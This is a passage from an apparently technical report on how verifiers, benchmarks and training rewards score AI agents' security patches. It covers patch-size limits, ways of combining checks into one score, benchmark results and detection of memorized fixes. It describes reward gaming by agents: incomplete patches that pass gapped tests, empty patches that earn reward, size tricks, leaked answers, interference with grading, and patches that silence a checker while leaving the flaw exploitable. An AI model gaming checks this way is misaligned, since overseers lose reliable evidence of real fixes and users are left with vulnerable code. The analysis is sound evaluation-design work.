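4. If no group can go, split the changes into smaller groups and repeat. Stop when every group is a single change and none can go.

GenProg, the early repair tool discussed above, used delta debugging to clean up its patches, because its search often left irrelevant edits behind.

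Most of the time spent minimizing a patch goes to running the tests. A patch with n changes needs n² + 3n runs in the worst case, according to *An Automated Testing and Debugging Toolkit for Gate-Level Logic Synthesis Applications* (2022). For 20 changes, that is 460 runs, or more than 38 hours of computing if each build and test takes five minutes. Checking whether a patch is already 1-minimal takes only one run per change, or 100 minutes in this example.

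Grouping related changes also reduces the computation needed. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* reports significant improvements from grouping code changes by file or function and skipping combinations that cannot work. But coarse groups can hide unnecessary edits. If a function contains one necessary change and ten cosmetic ones, a verifier that can only keep or undo the whole group will keep all eleven.

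A 1-minimal patch is not always the smallest one. Suppose patch E renames the file server's `SHARED` variable to `ROOT` everywhere. Undoing the rename in any one place breaks the program, because some of the code then refers to a name that doesn't exist. A verifier that undoes one change at a time would classify every part of the rename as necessary, although the whole rename could be removed without affecting the fix.

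The method can also mark useful changes as surplus. Comments, documentation and new regression tests do not affect whether the existing tests pass, so the verifier has to exclude them from the check. Missing tests are a more serious problem. If the hidden security tests attack only the download handler, undoing patch D's change to the preview handler makes no test fail. The verifier would mark that change as unnecessary, and a tool that removed it would turn patch D into patch C, leaving the preview handler open to attack.

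## Where small patches and complete fixes conflict

Since short patches are easier to review and backport, a verifier could give the shorter of two patches a higher score when both pass the same tests. For small, local bugs, this seems to have little effect on correctness. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair programs, once with a reward for correct repairs only and once with an added penalty for large edits. The two versions passed almost the same share of Python tasks, 89.8% and 91.2%, but the share of attempts that passed without editing more lines than the known fix rose from 47.4% to 81.6%. Zhu and colleagues got a similar result on real Java bugs. After they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to make small edits, its average repair shrank from 40.3 token edits to 34.5, and its pass rate stayed just under 15%.

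These results may not apply to vulnerabilities, because the researchers mostly worked with bugs that have small fixes. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model with an "edit only" reward, it passed 77.5% of the tasks, compared with 73.5% for a model rewarded only for correctness. They attribute the higher score largely to their dataset, in which a small edit is always enough to reach the correct solution, which may not be true of a security flaw.

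There seems to be no published study of whether short security patches are correct more often than long ones, although a limited search could have missed one. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who developed Kumushi. Their reviewers checked each patch for edits unrelated to the flaw and found such edits in 65 of 248 root-cause fixes (26%) and 11 of 57 symptom fixes (19%). The difference was not statistically significant for either of the two tools, so unrelated edits did not indicate that a patch was wrong.

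A large patch can also be incomplete. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed all of their checks and found that about 7% of those from Codex only partly fixed the root cause. They describe these patches as overly invasive but do not report how many correct patches were equally invasive, so it is unclear whether a size check would have helped find the incomplete ones.

### The shortest patch that passes

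An agent can usually write a short guard at the crash site without knowing what caused the crash. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 20 of the 57 symptom fixes were guards of this kind. Most of them would probably have passed a size limit, and an agent that must keep its patch small has less reason to look for the cause.

*Well Begun is Half Done* (2025) describes a patch from another repair tool, LoopRepair, that only added a check for a null pointer. The patch stopped the reported exploit, but the researchers judged it incorrect because it was not equivalent to the developers' patch. That standard is strict, and failing it does not show that an attacker could get past the check.

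Correct fixes are often short checks too, but the check has to be in the right place. Of the 248 root-cause fixes, 85 enforced a correct bound before the program accessed memory.

Two patches for libsndfile, an audio library, show the difference. The library decodes one audio format in groups of four bytes per channel, without checking that the data in each block divides evenly into these groups. A malicious file whose data doesn't divide evenly can make the decoder write past the end of a buffer. Codex identified the missing check, but its final patch mostly checked each write inside the decoding loop. Kumushi's patch made the library reject such files before decoding them. Both patches were only a few lines long, so their length would hardly have distinguished them.

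Sometimes a complete fix takes more investigation than a guard at the crash site, but hardly any more code. In another mruby bug, the compiler replaced a two-byte instruction with a three-byte one after setting a jump's target. The jump then landed in the middle of the new instruction, and the virtual machine crashed later. The developers fixed this by adding one condition to the compiler. Codex wrote its own tool to display the bytecode and used it to find an equivalent place for the condition, while Kumushi added a guard at the crash site.

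### One flaw in several places

Size and completeness conflict more directly when the same flaw appears in several places. Patch D for the file server adds a five-line function and changes one line in each of the two handlers, for a total of seven line edits. Patch C can add the same function but change only the download handler, for a total of six. A limit of six edits would reject D and accept C, even though C leaves the preview handler open to attack.

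The gap grows with the number of handlers, because a complete repair of n handlers takes 5 + n edits, while a repair of one handler always takes 6. The size of a complete fix also depends on how the original program was organised. If all the handlers already built their paths through one shared function, a developer could fix them all in that function.

Agents do write patches like C. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 9 of the 57 symptom fixes repaired one place that called or used faulty code but left the shared fault in place, so equivalent callers could still trigger it. Another 3 fixed one crash location but missed a different path to the same fault. These patches had passed 12 hours of fuzzing.

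Removing changes one at a time doesn't resolve the conflict, because the result depends on the hidden tests. Suppose the verifier splits patch D into three changes: the new `safe_path` function, the call to it in the download handler, and the call to it in the preview handler. The functional tests request an ordinary download and an ordinary preview. One set of security tests attacks only the download handler, and a fuller set attacks both.

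| Change that the verifier undoes | What happens | Result with attacks on download only | Result with attacks on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `safe_path` function | Both handlers call a function that does not exist, so ordinary requests fail | Needed | Needed |
| The call in the download handler | Attacks on download work again | Needed | Needed |
| The call in the preview handler | Attacks on preview work again | Unnecessary | Needed |

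With the narrower tests, the verifier removes the call in the preview handler from D and keeps the other two changes, which produces C. C and D would get the same result from these tests alone, but the minimality check scores C above D. The check therefore penalizes the complete repair because of a gap in the security tests.

A benchmark's developers could look for such gaps by running this procedure on the reference patch before they score any agent. If they can remove part of the patch and every test still passes, either that part is unnecessary or a test is missing, and a person has to decide which.

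### Reference patches of the wrong size

A size limit based on patch D would allow both edits, but the limit's usefulness depends on the quality of the reference patch. When Shen and colleagues checked the reference patches for PatchBench, they dropped tasks whose labelled fix missed the root cause. More often, a fix was sound but came with unrelated changes, which they removed by hand. They do not say how many patches were in each group.

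Unrelated changes in the reference patch make the size limit too loose. Suppose the file server's maintainers had committed patch D together with 93 lines of tidying. The reference would then contain 100 line edits, and a verifier that allowed patches up to that size might accept patch E despite its needless rewrite. Next to this reference, patch D alone would appear far smaller than necessary.

If the maintainers had instead committed the incomplete patch C, the verifier would take six edits as the correct size and count D's repair of the preview handler as over-editing. Wang and colleagues did not treat developers' patches as ground truth, because earlier studies had found that such patches often fix only part of a flaw or only its symptoms.

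If the reference patch doesn't fix the flaw, a size limit based on it is meaningless. The mislabelled Skia commit deleted three lines that defined a macro and left the buffer overflow in place, so there is no reason to expect a real fix to be about three lines long.

Even a correct, minimal reference patch may be a poor guide to patch size when an agent repairs the flaw elsewhere. For three of the agents that Shen and colleagues tested, about 40% of patches had no measurable similarity to the reference. They interpret this as a sign that the patches changed entirely different places. Some of those patches may have been wrong, but a valid repair in a different place can need more or fewer lines than the reference.

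### Meeting a size limit without a simpler repair

An agent could also satisfy a size measure without making its repair any simpler. Researchers have documented some of the patches in the table below, but their experiments did not limit patch size. The results show that such patches can pass tests, but they don't show that agents write them to improve a size score.

| What the patch does | Measures that it can satisfy | Evidence |
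|---|---|---|
| Repairs only the place that the tests attack | All measures of size | Documented, as in the incomplete fixes above |
| Deletes the vulnerable feature | Share of remaining lines that match the original, and sometimes the number of changed lines | Documented in early repair tools and in recent agents |
| Puts several statements on one line | Number of changed lines | Merely possible |
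| Moves code into a file or function that the verifier does not count | Number of changed lines, edit distance | Merely possible |
| Changes a setting or library version that brings in much more code | Number of changed lines and files | Merely possible |

A Python patch can be made shorter by putting more code on each line. In patch D's `safe_path` function, moving the `raise` statement onto the same line as its `if` would cut the function from five lines to four without changing its logic, but the combined line would be harder to read. Counting tokens after removing differences in formatting, as Zhu and colleagues do, largely prevents this, but an agent could still replace several plain steps with one dense expression that uses fewer tokens.

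Their measure compares only the bodies of the repaired functions, so it would probably miss the change if an agent moved most of its new code into a helper function outside the body. They report no cases of this, and it matters less for their tasks, which each contain one short function. For a whole repository, a verifier should count every file in the final patch, including new files, and check whether any changed setting brings in other code.

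### Using size without favouring incomplete fixes

The simplest safeguard is to consider size only after a patch has passed the security and functional tests. Ke and colleagues apply their size penalty only to correct repairs, so a failing patch gets no credit for being small. Similarly, when reviewers in the study by Wang and colleagues compared two patches, they preferred a root-cause fix to a symptom fix and used the number of unrelated changes only to decide between patches that were otherwise close.

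The reviewers could judge whether a patch fixed the root cause, but an automatic verifier has only its tests. If no test attacks the preview handler, patch C passes and then beats D on size. Checking size last therefore helps only when the tests detect the failure.

A looser limit leaves more room for valid alternatives. Ke and colleagues count a repair as precise if it passes the tests and makes at most p times as many line edits as the known fix. They report results for p = 1, 1.5 and 2. The table shows results on 164 Python functions with hand-made bugs. The models are old, but the figures show how much the limit affects the scores.

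| Model | Passes the tests | Also within 1× | Also within 1.5× | Also within 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 53.3% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.7% | 44.9% | 47.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained for correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 48.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained with a size penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 82.1% | 89.5% |

Even the loosest limit excludes more than a quarter of the passing repairs from each of the first three models for rewriting too much code. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.5 makes little difference, probably because many of the known fixes are very short. When the known fix is a single edit, both limits allow only one edit. For short fixes, a fixed allowance, such as ten extra lines, would work better than a multiple of the known fix's size.

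This rule also gives no bonus to a patch that is smaller than the reference. With patch D as the reference, C and D would both be within the limit, so C would gain nothing by leaving out the preview handler. But if the reference is incomplete, a complete fix can still exceed a loose limit. With patch C as the reference, a limit of 2 allows 12 edits, enough to repair seven handlers but not eight.

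Another option is to restrict what a patch may change instead of how long it may be. Shen and colleagues told their agents not to make unrelated changes, but their verifier did not check for such changes. Restricting scope would allow D, because both of its edits repair the same flaw, and would exclude the needless rewrite in E.

Such a rule is hard to automate. In the study by Wang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a patch contained unrelated edits 84% of the time for Codex and 74% for Kumushi. Kumushi's prompt asked for a minimal patch, but 28% of its plausible patches still contained unrelated edits, compared with 22% for Codex, which received no such guidance from the researchers.

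Simple limits on scope can also do harm. Atlantis, a repair system from the AI Cyber Challenge, includes a component that confines each patch to a single function. Shen and colleagues think fixed constraints of this kind are one reason Atlantis did worse than general-purpose agents. Patch D would break the rule because it changes two handlers and adds a function.

Wang and colleagues suggest an automatic check for patches that may be too narrow, which a size limit tends to favour. It would flag a patch that changes only functions on the crash stack and leaves alone the code that their analysis ranks as a likely cause. They have not built the check, and it would probably flag some correct fixes, since the right place for a fix is often on the crash stack.

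The safest choice for a benchmark is probably to report patch size separately from the pass rate. Readers could then see when two agents solve equally many tasks but one writes much larger patches, and agents would not rank higher for writing short, incomplete patches. When a language-model judge rejected a patch for a reason that affected neither security nor function, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues kept the verifier's verdict, so these objections did not change their pass rate. Developers who use a verifier for training have less freedom because they usually have to combine all their goals into one reward.

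## Combining the checks into one score or reward

A verifier may run half a dozen checks on a patch, but a leaderboard ranks agents by one number, and reinforcement learning needs one reward for each attempt. The rule for combining the checks determines how much credit a partial fix gets and whether an agent gets any credit for leaving the code unchanged.

### Six patches under four rules

Suppose the hidden tests for the file server send four attacks, trying a `../` path and an absolute path through both the download handler and the preview handler. Two functional tests request an ordinary download and an ordinary preview. Each patch gets three scores between 0 and 1.

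- The security score *s* is the share of the four attacks that the patch blocks.
- The function score *f* is the share of the two ordinary requests that still work.
- The size score *m* is 1 for a patch of up to seven line edits, the size of patch D. For a larger patch, it is 7 divided by the number of edits. Assume that patch E makes 70 edits, so its size score is 0.1.

Here are four simple ways to combine these scores, with invented weights:

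- All checks must pass: 1 if *s* and *f* are both 1, otherwise 0.
- Weighted sum: 0.5*s* + 0.3*f* + 0.2*m*.
- Product: *s* × *f* × *m*.
- Correctness first: 0.8 + 0.2*m* if *s* and *f* are both 1, otherwise 0.

The table also includes an empty patch, which changes nothing.

| Patch | *s* | *f* | *m* | All must pass | Weighted sum | Product | Correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
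| A: refuses `../` in both handlers | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B: refuses every download | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C: checks the real path in download only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D: checks the real path in both handlers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| E: same as D, plus a rewrite | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

The all-pass rule gives a score of zero to any patch that leaves the server open to attack. But it gives D and E the same score, and it scores A, which blocks half of the attacks, the same as an empty patch.

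Under the weighted sum, the empty patch scores 0.50 because it breaks nothing and adds no code. B scores higher, although it takes downloads away from users. The ranking also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.4 for security, 0.3 for function and 0.3 for size, C would score 0.80 and E 0.73, so an incomplete repair would rank above a complete one.

The product gives the empty patch zero because the patch blocks no attacks. But E also scores very low, below B, because multiplying by its poor size score lowers the whole result. The correctness-first method avoids both problems in this example.

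As before, C would get full marks under all four rules if no test attacked the preview handler.

### When every check must pass

CWE-bench uses the all-pass rule, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write as a formula:

R = S × F

S is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits, F is 1 if the functional tests still pass, and each is 0 otherwise. The combined score R is 1 only when both S and F are 1. An empty patch always scores 0, because the unmodified repository in every accepted task fails at least one of the two checks.

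In results dated November 2026, eleven agents made four attempts at each of 250 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 67.1% of its attempts. The table compares it with two other agents. The number of tasks DeepSeek always passed and the number each agent never passed are calculated from the published figures.

| Agent | Attempts passed | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed | Mean cost per attempt |
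|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code + Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 132 | 66 | 52 | $1.85 |
| Codex + GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 138 | 44 | 68 | $3.87 |
| OpenCode + DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 92 | 92 | 66 | $0.04 |

GPT-6 Astra passes fewer attempts than Claude Opus 5.5 but is more consistent, which matters to a user who can't tell which of four patches is good. With a reliable verifier to pick out the successful attempt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would be slightly better than GPT-6 Astra, because it solved 184 tasks at least once, compared with 182. It also cost about a hundredth as much.

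The overall score also hides differences between kinds of vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall but had the highest pass rate in three of the ten weakness classes, the same number that Claude Opus 5.5 led outright.

Shen and colleagues apply the all-pass rule to PatchBench's longer list of security and functional checks. The last column below is the PoC rate divided by the solve rate, which shows how much a PoC-only verifier would inflate each agent's score.

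| Agent | Stops the supplied PoC | Solves the task | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 1.64× |
| OpenHands + GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 1.69× |
| Claude Code + Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 1.72× |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% | 1.90× |
| OpenHands + Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 1.94× |
| OpenHands + Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 1.77× |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% | 1.69× |
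| OpenHands + GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 2.27× |
| OpenHands + Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 2.26× |
| OpenHands + Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 1.83× |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 29.6% | 1.57× |

On average, the agents stop the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solve only 45.3%, so PoC-only scoring overstates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. Dividing an old PoC-only score by this average won't reliably correct it, because the factor ranges from 1.57 to 2.27. PoC-only scoring also changes the ranking of the agents. GPT-5 has the fourth-highest PoC rate but ranks eighth by tasks solved, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stops far fewer PoCs.

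A larger budget would not close much of the gap. Each agent could spend up to $5 per task, except Atlantis, which could spend $20. When Shen and colleagues raised Codex's limit to $25, its solve rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

Each check a benchmark adds makes the all-pass rule stricter, even for correct patches, because a single mistaken rejection fails the patch. If four checks each wrongly rejected 3% of correct patches, independently of one another, about 11% of correct patches would fail. Each check therefore has to be very reliable when a benchmark uses many of them.

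### What a pass or fail leaves out

A score of zero doesn't show what went wrong. The PatchBench percentages imply that Codex failed 87 of the 213 tasks. It failed only the security checks in 25 of them, only the functional checks in 48, and both in 14. Broken behaviour was the more common problem, which someone trying to improve the agent couldn't tell from the solve rate alone. In CWE-bench, a zero can also mean that the model's provider refused the request, for instance because a safety filter blocked it.

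A benchmark can solve this by publishing the result of each check next to the overall score, as Shen and colleagues do. In training, the missing detail causes another problem. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, a model attempts the same task several times. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If every attempt gets the same reward, none is above or below average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

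Pass/fail rewards often produce such ties. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on only 44 of the 250 CWE-bench tasks. If these had been training runs with groups of four attempts, the model would have learned nothing from the other 206 tasks. The problem is also severe for a weak model on hard tasks. If it has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 15% of the time.

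Partial credit separates many attempts that would otherwise get the same reward. An attempt that blocks half of the attacks gets a higher reward than one that blocks none, so the model can improve before it solves a task. But partial credit also gives the model ways to raise its reward without repairing anything.

### A weighted sum in a training environment

DeepSource, a company that makes code-analysis tools, combines checks in a weighted sum in DeepSource Gym, a prototype environment for training agents on security fixes. The environment has one task so far, which is to fix a path traversal vulnerability in a popular Go library. The main check is a static checker, which searches the source code for the vulnerable pattern without running the code.

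The table gives the published weights, which the company calls illustrative, and the points an empty patch could get, assuming the environment has no special rule for empty patches and gives them full marks for size.

| Component | Weight | Empty patch |
|---|---|---|
| The static checker no longer finds the vulnerability | 0.40 | 0 |
| The patch introduces no new issues | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The regression tests pass | 0.20 | 0 or 0.20 |
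| Code quality across the repository | 0.10 | 0 |
| The patch is small | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.30 or 0.50 |

The empty patch earns 0.30 if the regression tests include the exploit, because the unpatched library fails them, and 0.50 if they test only ordinary behaviour. DeepSource adapted its tests from the PoC, so the lower figure should apply. However, the prototype's code-quality component is a placeholder that always returns full marks, which would raise the total to 0.40.

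Rewarding an empty patch matters most on hard tasks. Suppose a successful repair scores about 1, and a failed attempt breaks the tests and introduces a new issue, scoring at most 0.15. If an empty patch scores 0.40, attempting a repair gives a higher average reward only if it succeeds more than about 29% of the time. Below that rate, training would push the model towards submitting nothing. Under the all-pass rule, any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

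DeepSource ran ten models on the task, for 29 attempts in total. All 29 patches removed the static checker's warning, but two of the three from GPT-5.3-Codex left the path traversal exploitable. The regression tests caught both. One of these patches scored 0.799 instead of the 0.997 it would have scored without the tests, which DeepSource presents as its defence against gaming working as intended.

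That is a weak defence, since a patch that leaves the library open to attack still keeps about 80% of the reward. If a group also contains working repairs, training would favour them because they score higher. But if every attempt in a group wrongly passes the checker and fails the tests, those with the shortest patches score highest.

The size component varied a lot. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.96, 0.00 and 0.93 in three attempts at the same task, so a single run is weak evidence of how much a model over-edits. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.48, one of the lowest scores, although its average excess was among the smallest when Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing in small Python functions. DeepSource attributes Opus's longer patches to a habit acquired in training. The patches could also have been more thorough, which a size score doesn't measure.

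DeepSource says it does not yet know whether the weights suit other kinds of vulnerability, or whether training on such environments improves a model's repairs elsewhere. It also expects large training runs to reveal unanticipated ways of exploiting the reward.

### A product of size and test results

Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, use a product to train models to make smaller edits to code that another model wrote. Their tasks come from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, in Rust software. A model receives one function and has to make the change that the developers made. The reward is

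R = R_sim × R_exec

R_sim scores the size of the edit. It starts from D = (c + 1)(l + 1), where c is the number of characters changed and l the number of lines. Let D_m be this value for the model's edit and D_h for the developers' own edit. Then

R_sim = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D_m / D_h)

R_exec gives 0.2 if the program builds, up to 0.4 for tests that the function already passed, and up to 0.4 for tests that it used to fail.

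In the examples below, the developers changed 100 characters on 4 lines, and every correct edit passes all the tests.

| Edit | Characters and lines changed | R_sim | R_exec | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, and the program builds | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Empty, and the program does not build | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, same size as the developers' | 100 and 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
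| Correct, three times the characters on the same number of lines | 300 and 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct, three times the characters and lines | 300 and 12 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

An empty patch can earn 0.60 here, though it earned zero under the invented product rule. It earns credit because one of the two factors is a weighted sum that rewards building the program and passing the old tests. Once D_m is more than about twice D_h, a correct edit earns less than an empty patch.

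This matters less in the *CROCODIL* experiments than it seems from the table, because unchanged code often failed to build. When the trained model returned a function unchanged, the program built only 19% to 37% of the time, depending on which model had written the function. The builds probably failed because the rest of the pull request had changed the surrounding code.

This reward would have to change for security tasks. A vulnerable program normally builds and passes its old tests, so an empty patch would usually earn the full 0.60. A developer could, for example, multiply the reward by a security score that is zero when the patch blocks no attacks.

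The reward also keeps rising as an edit shrinks below the size of the developers' edit. A correct edit with half as many characters and lines would receive 0.91, so patch C would outscore patch D if it wrongly passed the tests.

### Size counts only after the tests pass

Ke and colleagues developed PRepair, the training method with a size penalty described earlier. A wrong repair always gets 0. A correct repair gets 1 minus a small penalty that depends on how its size compares with the other correct attempts in the same group:

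R = 1 − β × σ(z)

Here z is how many standard deviations the edit's size is above or below the average for the group's correct edits. σ turns z into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the largest possible penalty. In the main Python experiment β was 0.05, so an average-sized correct edit earned 0.975 and no correct edit could earn less than 0.95.

This scores every correct repair well above every wrong one, including an empty patch. It needs no reference patch and doesn't penalize a model for a bug that requires a long fix, because the other correct attempts will be long too.

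Even so, a small size penalty can have a large effect on training. Standard GRPO divides the differences between rewards by their spread within the group. When every attempt in a group passes, the rewards differ only because of patch size, and the division magnifies those small differences. If the tests have gaps, even a size penalty of a few percent could therefore do harm.

As a further safeguard, Ke and colleagues apply the penalty only when enough of the attempts in a group are correct (80% in the main Python experiment). This seems to have made little difference. Without it, the model passed 90.7% of the Python tasks instead of 91.2%, a gap of less than one task in 164. The strength of the penalty, β, mattered more. Raising it to 0.25 lowered the pass rate to 88.8% and the share of attempts that passed without editing more lines than the known fix from 81.6% to 77.9%.

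Zhu and colleagues also consider size only for repairs that pass, but their rule can score a correct repair below a wrong one. A failed repair gets −0.2. A repair that passes gets 0.1 minus its excess edit distance, so one as small as the known fix gets 0.1. A correct repair scores below a wrong one when its excess is above 0.3. The 80-token rewrite in the earlier worked example had an excess of 0.4175, so it would get about −0.32 even if it passed every test.

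That may be acceptable for their tasks, where a tiny fix always exists, but it would be risky for vulnerabilities. If the reference patch were incomplete, a complete repair could be so much larger than the reference that it would score lower than a failed repair.

### What training for smaller edits achieved

All three research groups got models to make smaller edits without lowering the pass rate in their main comparisons. The table shows one result from each group, but the rows are not directly comparable because the groups used different models, tasks and measures of size. The *CROCODIL* row compares the trained model with the original model, while each of the other two rows compares its trained model with one trained only for correctness.

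| Training | Test | Pass rate | Size of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, Olmo3 7B | Rust functions written by Qwen3.5 | 16.9% → 19.1% | Edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1: 0.54 → 0.20 |
| Ke and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Bugs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware | 68.4% → 68.7% | Attempts that pass and edit no more lines than the known fix: 8.5% → 68.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Python bugs of kinds not seen in training | 73.5% → 78.2% | Excess edit distance: 0.189 → 0.050 |

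The Verilog result also shows how much a correctness-only reward can encourage over-editing. Training for correctness alone raised the model's pass rate from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of attempts that passed without editing more lines than the known fix fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

In the *CROCODIL* experiment, the trained model returned the function unchanged in about 20% of cases, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to the size reward. This explains part of the fall in average distance from 0.54 to 0.20 across all tasks. On the tasks that both the original and the trained model solved, the average fell only from 0.31 to 0.22. That comparison is better evidence that the model learned to make smaller edits, although those tasks were probably easier too.

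Zhong and colleagues also read cases where only one of the two models succeeded. The original model often failed because it added unrequested code. In one task, which needed a single new case for another processor architecture, the trained model added only that case, while the original model invented a whole data type with invalid syntax and the build failed.

The trained model tended to fail in the opposite way, by leaving out necessary changes. It often did not update every use of a renamed identifier in the function. In one such task, it had to replace one error type with another but kept the old return type. A reward for small edits might cause similar omissions in security fixes that must reach every vulnerable handler. None of the three groups trained or tested models on vulnerabilities.

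A size penalty can also make repeated attempts less useful. With a smaller Qwen model on Python, Ke and colleagues found that the penalty barely changed the pass rate for a single attempt (79.1% with it, 80.5% without). But the chance that at least one of ten attempts would pass was 81.1% with the penalty, compared with 88.4% for correctness-only training and 86.5% before any training. The model had probably learned to make nearly the same repair each time. The 7-billion-parameter model did not have this drop.

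Results depend on the training method as well as the reward. Zhu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate known minimal fixes. On the kinds of bug it had seen in training, this model passed 93.2% of tasks with almost no excess edits. On new kinds of bug, its pass rate fell to 45.8%, and its score on a general coding benchmark dropped from 32.6% to 17.7%. The model trained with reinforcement learning passed about 80% of tasks on familiar kinds of bug and 78% on new ones, and scored 33.2% on the general benchmark.

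## Passing by recalled fixes, leaked answers or interference with grading

A model can do well on kinds of bug it has seen before and badly on new ones, as the fine-tuned model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did. A verifier can't detect this from a single patch. Patch D for the file server passes whether the agent worked out the repair, remembered it from training data or copied it from a file left within reach. An agent might even pass with a bad patch by altering files or results the verifier relies on. Recall, copying and interference all raise a score without showing that the agent could repair a flaw nobody has fixed yet.

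### Patches that match the developers' fix

Many vulnerability benchmarks use publicly known flaws, so models may have trained on the fixes. Shen and colleagues found a suspicious case in SEC-bench involving the image library OpenEXR. Codex added the same boundary check as the developers, at the same point in the program and with the same return value. It also added a comment, worded the error messages differently and changed a loop bound elsewhere.

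A plain comparison of the text would make these two patches look quite different. Shen and colleagues therefore built a similarity measure called DiffBLEU, which adapts CodeBLEU to patches. It combines four scores, each between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × tokens + 0.3 × keywords + 0.2 × structure + 0.2 × data flow

The first two scores compare the changed lines. The token score measures how many short runs of tokens the two patches share, and the keyword score does the same but gives more weight to words such as `if` and `while`. Before the comparison, the tool removes comments and replaces literal values, such as the text of error messages, with placeholders. It also compares added and deleted lines separately, so adding a check never counts as a match for deleting one.

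The other two scores compare only the parts of the surrounding code that are connected to the change. The structure score is based on matching pieces of the syntax tree, and the data-flow score is based on values that pass between variables in the same way.

A patch that scores above 0.75 counts as memorized. Identical changed lines contribute only 0.6, so the surrounding code must also partly match.

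The team chose this threshold using patches that the model Kimi K2.6 wrote for 100 vulnerabilities. Three security researchers judged by majority vote whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' fix. On patches for another 100 vulnerabilities, DiffBLEU separated similar from different patches better than the other measures the team tried, including CodeBLEU. It flagged no patch that the researchers considered different. They considered 1.1% of the patches below the threshold to be similar.

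With 100 patches, 1.1% must be one missed patch among roughly 90, so the measure flagged about ten. Getting all ten right is encouraging but not conclusive. A measure that is wrong about one flagged patch in ten, on average, would still get ten right in a row about a third of the time.

Shen and colleagues then applied DiffBLEU to 300 SEC-bench tasks under two conditions. In the first, a model saw the sanitizer's report and the code the developers had changed, and wrote a patch without access to the repository. In the second, the same model worked as an agent with the whole repository, the PoC and the build commands. The table shows the share of patches above the threshold.

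| Model | Without repository access | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

### Whether similarity shows memory

The reviewers judged how similar the patches were, but not why. Two developers working independently may write almost the same fix, particularly when it adds a missing bounds check. For the file server, many programmers would resolve the path and compare it with the shared folder, as patch D does.

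A match in arbitrary details, such as the exact wording of the developers' error message, would be better evidence of copying because it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. DiffBLEU ignores such details by design, because differences in them can hide a match between two patches that do the same thing. In the OpenEXR example, the patches differed in the wording of their error messages, among other things, which slightly weakens the case that the agent recalled the fix.

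The rise from 11% to 25% also has more than one possible explanation. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent gathers better context from the repository, which helps the model recall the fix. But an agent can also compile its patch, replay the PoC and discard the patch if it fails. If this testing leads to better patches, more of them should resemble the developers' fixes even without recall.

Recall of whole patches also can't explain the very high SEC-bench scores. Codex passed 292 of the 300 tasks, and DiffBLEU flagged about 66 of its patches. Even if all the flagged patches passed, so did about 226 of the other 234. Most of the inflation on that benchmark must come from something else, such as patches that only suppress the crash.

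The developers' tests also limit how much of the agents' success recall can explain. Le and colleagues argue that if agents succeeded mainly by recalling the developers' fixes exactly, most of their patches would also pass the developers' tests. About a third of Claude Opus 4.7's PoC-stopping patches failed these tests, which an exact copy would pass, so at least those patches were not exact copies. Exact recall could still account for a quarter of the patches, but not for nearly all of them.

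Neither limit covers partial memory. A model might remember that a certain function lacked a check, or that the fault was in the compiler, and then write the patch in its own words. DiffBLEU could miss this, even though remembering the detail would save the agent much of the work. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace a patch to specific training data, because the companies do not publish that data. The 25% is therefore best read as the share of patches that deserve suspicion, and it could overstate or understate how often memory helped.

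### Making an old flaw unfamiliar

A benchmark can make recalled fixes less useful by changing the code in which the flaw appears. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues did this in two stages, which they call vulnerability transplant and code mutation.

The transplant moves an old flaw into a newer version of the same project:

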